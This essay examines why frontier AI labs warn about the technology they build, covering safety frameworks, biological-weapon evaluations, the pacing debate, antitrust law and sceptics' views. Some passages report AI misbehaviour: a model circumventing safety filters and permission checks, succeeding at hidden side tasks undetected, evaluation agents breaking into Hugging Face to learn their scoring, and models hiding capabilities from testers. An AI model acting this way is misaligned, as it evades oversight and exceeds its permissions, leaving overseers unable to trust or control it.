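# Why AI labs warn about the technology they build, and the fear that states will steal it or coerce their researchers

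## What frontier AI labs hold, and what they warn about

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. The main ones in the West are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees; Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are some months behind. Most of these companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

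Which companies count as frontier labs is partly for lawmakers to decide. Anthropic's (2026) proposed regulatory framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. Because the definition includes storage, a lab can create a catastrophic risk with a model it never sells.

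Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, or retrain it to remove the refusals the lab built in. Companies that publish their weights, as several of the Chinese ones do, have chosen to give up that control. A lab also holds research secrets, the methods and know-how behind a model. RAND, an American research institute whose five security levels grade how well a lab protects its weights, calls these secrets algorithmic insights. Stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them, but a thief who has the know-how can use it to help train the next model.

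A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if nobody could control it. The standard example is finding and exploiting flaws in software. Before testing for such an ability, evaluators have to specify who is using the model, what they are trying to do, and how much the model adds to what they could have done without it. They call that added help "uplift", and a model that recites a textbook gives none to someone who owns the book.

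Labs publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (AI whose aims depart from what its developers intended) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in key fields such as AI. A separate document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's AI safety law and other rules, adds cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework.

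### Capability, behaviour and remaining risk

What a model can do is different from what it tends to do, and neither alone is enough to judge how much danger the public is in. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with their release in September, states that the two share identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but filters block it from certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and goes to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The two therefore have the same capabilities but differ in the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

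Behaviour is harder to assess. While its staff were trying out Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In separate tests, the same model was among the best Anthropic had measured at completing a hidden side task without detection. If a lab reported only one of these findings, readers' impression of the model would depend heavily on which one it chose.

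From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run for a large group of outside contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a risk report published in August 2026, and The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, called it the report's most serious disclosure. According to Lü Qian (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters for about 50,000 people and had also switched off logging, so normal monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of misuse, though the missing logs probably made this harder to check.

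### How a lab finds out what it has

Dangerous capabilities come with a model's general skill at science or coding. Nobody adds them on purpose, so the lab has to test for them. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons is among the fullest public examples of such testing.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain an existing type of weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to inventing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could use the model instead of hiring one.

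Anthropic did much of the testing on a version of the model without its trained refusals, since a refusal would hide the ability the testers wanted to measure. Some tests ran automatically, and Anthropic had set a threshold for notable performance on each.

| Automated test | Aimed at | Bar | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
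| Designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening | CB-1 | all criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | above the bar on both parts |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | a standard protein model | above the bar |

The model met every pass mark but one, including both that are relevant to the higher threshold. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to reports from people who had worked with the model.

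Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saving an expert meaningful time). Two chemists put the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These results are uncomfortably close to what the higher threshold describes, although that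 threshold concerns a handful of world-leading experts, and specialists like these are much more common.

Anthropic judged that the model fell below CB-2 because its thinking on open problems was not good enough. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and it tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. Its plans stayed too optimistic until a user objected, and it sometimes misstated the findings of scientific papers. Users who knew the field caught these errors but others carried them forward, which is a fair reason to think that experts are still needed.

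Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is a close judgment call. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outside reviewers agreed in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that the newer model probably falls short of CB-2, but they criticized the evidence. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of this part of the assessment, although it had arranged outside testing for other risks. The reviewers also estimated that the people in the RNA exercise had two to ten times the model's resources, so a bigger computing budget might have raised its score.

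In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the November release, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision that this model does not reach CB-2 either. He asked what higher number would have changed the answer, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump before it happened. Both are good points, because the thresholds can change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes that include updated thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research.

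A lab that says its model has a dangerous capability may mean that it has been unable to rule the capability out. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, the lower threshold, but it "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed and applies the safeguards. OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

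### Models the public cannot test

Outsiders can try the models that labs sell, but labs also hold stronger ones. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which its staff already used heavily for coding, generating data and long tasks that the model carries out on its own. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

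The public knows how strong Model 2 is only from Anthropic's own measurements. One internal test consists of 449 real problems from the company's research and engineering. Lü reported that Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, then the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5, which suggests that the test is noisy or that it measures something besides general ability. Anthropic conceded that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements and that it was less confident in its assessment than before.

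Even when a lab sells a model, its staff use it before customers do. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, was deployed within the company before it was released to customers. Until a model is released, outsiders depend on the lab for anything they learn about it.

They can get some help from independent evaluators, within limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of the August report on misaligned AI. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms for future work,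 after Anthropic announced fuller access for evaluators. Still, checking a company's reasoning from its own document is a much weaker test than checking the model. Readers of the published report have even less to go on, because Anthropic removed many of its figures on how much AI speeds up its research.

### What the warnings say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The statement did not explain how extinction would happen, which is partly why so many people could sign it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, by contrast, had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical"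 than valid in 2016, and he remained dismissive in the years after ChatGPT's release.

The warnings of 2026 are more specific, and they concern different dangers with different culprits. The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person or a state uses a model to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that have already occurred, including an espionage operation that it links to Russia. The operators' AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, checked whether security products detected the operation's malware and rebuilt it until none did. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyber cases; the attackers used weaker ones.

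Loss of control means that an AI system takes harmful actions nobody asked for, and people fail to notice or cannot stop it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

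Concentration of power remains a danger even if the technology works exactly as its owner wishes. A company or a government with far better AI than anyone else could use it to dominate rivals or its own citizens. Filters and customer vetting offer no protection against this, because whoever holds the weights, owner or thief, decides whether to apply them.

The last two dangers could both arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. In the February report, Anthropic warned that automated research under human control could speed up technical progress enough to upset the "balance of power both within and between nations". It also warned that if the AI systems themselves had dangerous goals, the same capability could lead them to initiate catastrophes.

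Anthropic has a threshold for this too. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. To assess acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of pace that it can attribute to AI. It found none in September. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the verdict on biology, objected to this one. He has a point, because an estimate of 1.9 with a range that reaches 3 cannot rule out a doubling.

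These companies describe what they are making as a possible catastrophe and keep making it, mostly on the argument that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. They keep their strongest models in-house and ask the public to believe them on evidence that they largely control. What they hold back can also go on sale soon afterward. Anthropic at first called Mythos too dangerous for the general public, but by late May 2026 it planned to release models of that level within weeks, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). People who doubt the warnings will wonder what the labs gain by them, while those who believe them will wonder why the labs do not stop. A government that believes them has a reason to want the weights, or the people who know how to make them, and can use published system cards to work out which lab to approach.

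## The labs' own argument for building what they warn about

The fullest statement of the labs' case is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026). Amodei argues there and in earlier writing that so many companies and countries can now build advanced AI that no single one of them can prevent it by abstaining, and that the danger depends on how carefully the builders work. In his view, a company at the frontier can study the newest models, push its rivals towards better habits and get a hearing from lawmakers more easily than one outside it, but no company can slow down by itself without giving up its place. He concludes that a careful company should build the technology, warn people about it, and ask for rules that bind every developer.

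The conclusion needs every one of those steps, and some have much better support than others.

### Would somebody else build it?

According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, when Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic, they expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reached the frontier, and concluded that such labs had to be there. Amodei still thinks so. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a company that refuses to build the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The benefits he lists include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years.

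Critics answer that the companies calling AI inevitable are making it so. Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change what is profitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, published on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about an earlier Amodei essay. He argued that Amodei had in effect committed himself to racing by stating flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

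Recent history mostly supports Amodei's argument. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab paused, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The American government has also shown little interest in stopping. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

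The premise holds for any one company, since OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow. That is a fair reply to people who want Anthropic to quit, but not to those who want governments to stop all the labs at once. The premise also doesn't establish how soon advanced AI will arrive, and Amodei's own case depends a good deal on that timing.

### Does it matter who builds it?

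Amodei thinks the chance that AI leads to disaster depends on the choices of the people who build it. They decide what safeguards a model has, how they train it, how closely they examine its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He therefore disagrees with treating the chance as fixed, as people did when they used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks.

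He is clearly right about misuse. A model with working filters and vetted customers is harder to turn into a weapon than one whose weights anybody can download, although Anthropic's long lapse with its contractors shows that a lab can have good filters and fail to run them. His claim is weaker for systems far more capable than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (giving a model the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If nobody knows how to control such a system, a careful lab may cause the same disaster as a careless one.

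The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that even careful builders could tell whether a model is safe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use. A model that is able and inclined to deceive its testers can also hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they can already trust the model. Felstead, a legal scholar who works on AI and antitrust, adds that each lab may believe itself more careful than its competitors, which cannot be true of all of them, and conclude that it should keep going.

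Häggström also questions whether the companies have permission to take such risks. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction for what advanced AI offers. Häggström replies that if every new model carried such a risk, the risks would accumulate, and by the 35th release extinction would be more likely than survival (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49).

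Amodei answers the objection that a lab should not build what it warns about by arguing that Anthropic makes the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. On his account, the technology will be built whether or not Anthropic takes part, and the only open question is who builds it. That is a decent reply if Anthropic makes the race safer, but the objection stands if the company mostly makes the race faster.

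### Safer, or only faster?

Amodei says a good company improves the others, which he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can put similar pressure on companies that lag behind.

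One episode from September fits the theory well. Amodei made an offer that a company with no models could not have made. He promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, including desks, badges and company laptops, along with the right to publish what they find. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

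Access to the newest models also matters for research. Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But outsiders can also act on the risks. METR, which is not a frontier lab, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and state legislators wrote the American laws on frontier AI. Anthropic supported those laws, and in June 2026 Amodei asked for binding rules, modelled on aviation safety, that would require developers to put frontier models through technical testing.

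Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is a serious drawback on his own view, because he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs spent the time on alignment. Suppose Anthropic's arrival meant that models reached those levels a year sooner. It would then have made things safer overall only if the race to the top reduced the risk more than an extra year of alignment work would have.

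Anthropic may also struggle to keep its habits as it grows. It raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. Dubach thinks the race to the top now conflicts with what Anthropic has become. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects that the firm currently winning the race should not set its pace.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy. Nobody can compare that record with what would have happened without Anthropic, and he is not a neutral judge of it. This step has the weakest evidence of any in the argument, and the case for founding a new frontier lab depends mainly on it.

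### Why no lab stops alone

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it would not go first. It argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide, and could let the least cautious developers catch up.

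These are better reasons against a long halt than against a short one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its frontier model development. By early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as a "generational leap", so the pause can hardly have made it fall behind. A lab that is several months ahead can use some of that time to be careful. But OpenAI and Anthropic are close together, and a lab that leads by only a few weeks has at most those weeks to use.

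### The race as a two-lab game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' predicament to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. A small example shows when warnings can help.

Suppose two labs each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause or race. In each cell the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

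| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Either way, A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both paused.

Talk does not change the outcome of this game. Suppose A announces that it will pause. B will race either way, to collect 4 if it believes A and to avoid the 0 if it doesn't. A can work this out, and would do better to break its promise and race too. A public warning about AI doesn't change the outcome either, unless it changes the payoffs.

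If a government imposes a penalty of 2 on any lab that races, racing alone is worth 2, less than the 3 from pausing together. Racing against another racer is worth −1, less than the 0 from being left behind. Pausing is then the best choice whatever the other lab does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, but it has to fall on both labs. If only A faces it, A pauses, B races, and they end up with 0 and 4. This is why the labs demand rules that bind everyone and constantly worry about China.

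If there is no penalty but both labs come to believe in the danger, each values racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4, because it might lose control of what it builds. The other payoffs stay the same. A now does better to pause if B pauses (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0), so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A should pause if p is greater than one half.

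In this second game, credible warnings can change whether the labs race. A warning may convince a rival that winning is worth 2, and that the lab giving the warning thinks so too and will probably pause. But both labs have to be persuaded. If B still believes that winning is worth 4, it will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race as well.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the payoff of 1 for both labs racing is contentious. With that payoff, a lab that expects its rival to race joins in, because standing aside would give it 0. But a second racer speeds up the race, and if that added enough danger to lower the payoff for both racing to −1, the lab would do better to stand aside. The dispute over new entrants is largely about how much danger they add.

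Real labs also face this choice more than once, which makes a pause more achievable than in the original game. Each lab can pause for as long as the other does, then race permanently after any breach. This strategy can sustain a pause if the chance of another round is always greater than one in three and each lab can see what the other did. Embedded evaluators could help with that visibility. Recursive self-improvement could make another round too unlikely, because a lab that wins one round might never need to play again.

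### The statement, the resignation and the September essay

Anthropic's June essay was the first explicit call from a frontier lab for a global way to pause. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Employees of several labs followed on July 28 with a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei later borrowed the phrase for his essays. Mowshowitz reprinted the statement's full text on his blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

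The 1,224 signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By one early count, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, about a tenth of its staff, with 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. SpaceXAI was absent. Amodei and Pachocki signed, both their companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

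The request was modest, since it did not require anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed like that about its safety. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how bad things are. Both may be right, but the vagueness left almost everything to settle later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the following week, defines "pacing" as controlling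 when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which a regulator could at least enforce.

On September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and announced the decision on X, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

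Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic to leave. Coxon told her that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This challenges the labs' central argument, because it matters much less which company leads if racing makes a careful company careless.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon, in posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising models that people struggle to check, wrote that extinction or something as bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Both were describing future models. Hubinger said the risk from present models was low, and that the danger would come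 from superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. Marks, speaking personally, named commercial pressure as one reason companies push ahead, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

These posts are good evidence of what some of the best-placed people in the field believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Axios itself called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That damages the labs' argument, because it is hard to see why a careful lab should hurry to be first at something it does not know how to do safely.

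Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and wanted "a lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his September essay. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, but that two developments had changed his mind. One was how much AI now helps build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, because he feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

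He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would have to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm it. Altman agreed that labs need to control the pace of frontier development. Elon Musk, whose company's staff had been missing from the July statement, posted, "Dario is right."

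### Whether the labs may lawfully agree

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the plan for companies in democratic countries. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release their products.

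Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An engineers' association once argued in the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger public safety. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI could be different, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a company's lawyers have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

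The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers pause similar models, and work resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, a lot if the labs sign a formal agreement, and something in between if each lab has a separate contract with a shared auditor. Commitments, checks and consequences for cheating could get two labs out of the game above, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warned that fear of such scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial.

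Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the labs' safety talks, not take part in them. But two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Constantin notes that the European Union could not grant Amodei's request even if asked, because it abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

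In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and ask for triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) presents paying subscribers as those a slowdown might harm. With no leaked emails or secret witnesses, the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, as Stan explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

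Two executives who publicly agree that AI should slow down have not obviously made a contract. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may cause the companies more trouble than anything in the essay. Felstead's warning about cautious lawyers now looks realistic, whatever the court decides.

Congress could get around the problem by requiring every frontier developer to stop at set capability thresholds. The labs would then be obeying the law and would need no agreement with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei moved in the same direction in his November essay, outlining legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a mechanism for pacing the frontier. Real sanctions in such a law would act as the penalty from the two-lab game.

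Many people who favour safety rules still oppose giving the companies an antitrust exemption. Felstead opposes any general exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that there are other ways to organise safety talks. Amodei had asked for something narrow, but the companies that approached Congress and federal regulators wanted a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means that it saw the bid as an attempt to keep out competitors. TechCentral.ie's report on the June essay noted that White House officials and others in the industry had already accused Anthropic of overstating the risks to slow its rivals.

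## The sceptics' explanations: publicity, favourable rules and investors

Sceptics agree that AI labs gain something by frightening people, but they disagree about what. Some think the warnings are advertising. Others think they are a bid for rules that would burden competitors, a distraction from harm that AI already does, or a way to recruit worried researchers and have an excuse ready. Evidence for one of these explanations can count against another. For instance, a company that frightens people to get strict rules has no reason to lobby against those rules.

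### The warnings of June 2026

Suspicion that the warnings were salesmanship grew in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about recursive self-improvement while preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* set out the sequence. On June 1 Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), about a week after closing an investment round that valued it at $965 billion. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. On June 8 OpenAI, last valued at $852 billion, also filed, and its leaders called for an international organisation that could slow AI development. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. On June 10 Amodei asked for binding regulation.

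Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* that the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its central safety pledge, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

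The press added some of the drama. Fortune reported in a headline that Anthropic was urging a global pause, but the company had asked for the option of one and attached conditions. The Star ran a story from the news agency AFP saying that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) made the much weaker forecast that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers".

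The timing is also weaker evidence against the companies than it seems. Both were releasing new models every four to six weeks, so almost any warning would have come close to a launch. A warning close to an IPO filing is more suspicious, because filings are much rarer. But OpenAI has been asking since 2023 for an international authority with power over the growth of AI capability, as The Star noted, so the IPO can't explain where the idea came from and at most explains why the company repeated it that week.

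### Fear as advertising

Sam Altman has bluntly accused a competitor of using warnings as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to selected organisations because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. Nine months earlier he had complained that he kept trying to "flash the warning lights" about AI and biological threats, and that the world was not taking his own company seriously.

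The charge assumes that danger attracts customers in two ways. First, customers take danger as a sign of quality, since a model that can find flaws in any bank's software can presumably fix a company's own code. Second, danger creates demand for protection. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence explained in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that if AI is a serious threat, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so spending that used to be optional becomes compulsory. Singh said the attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

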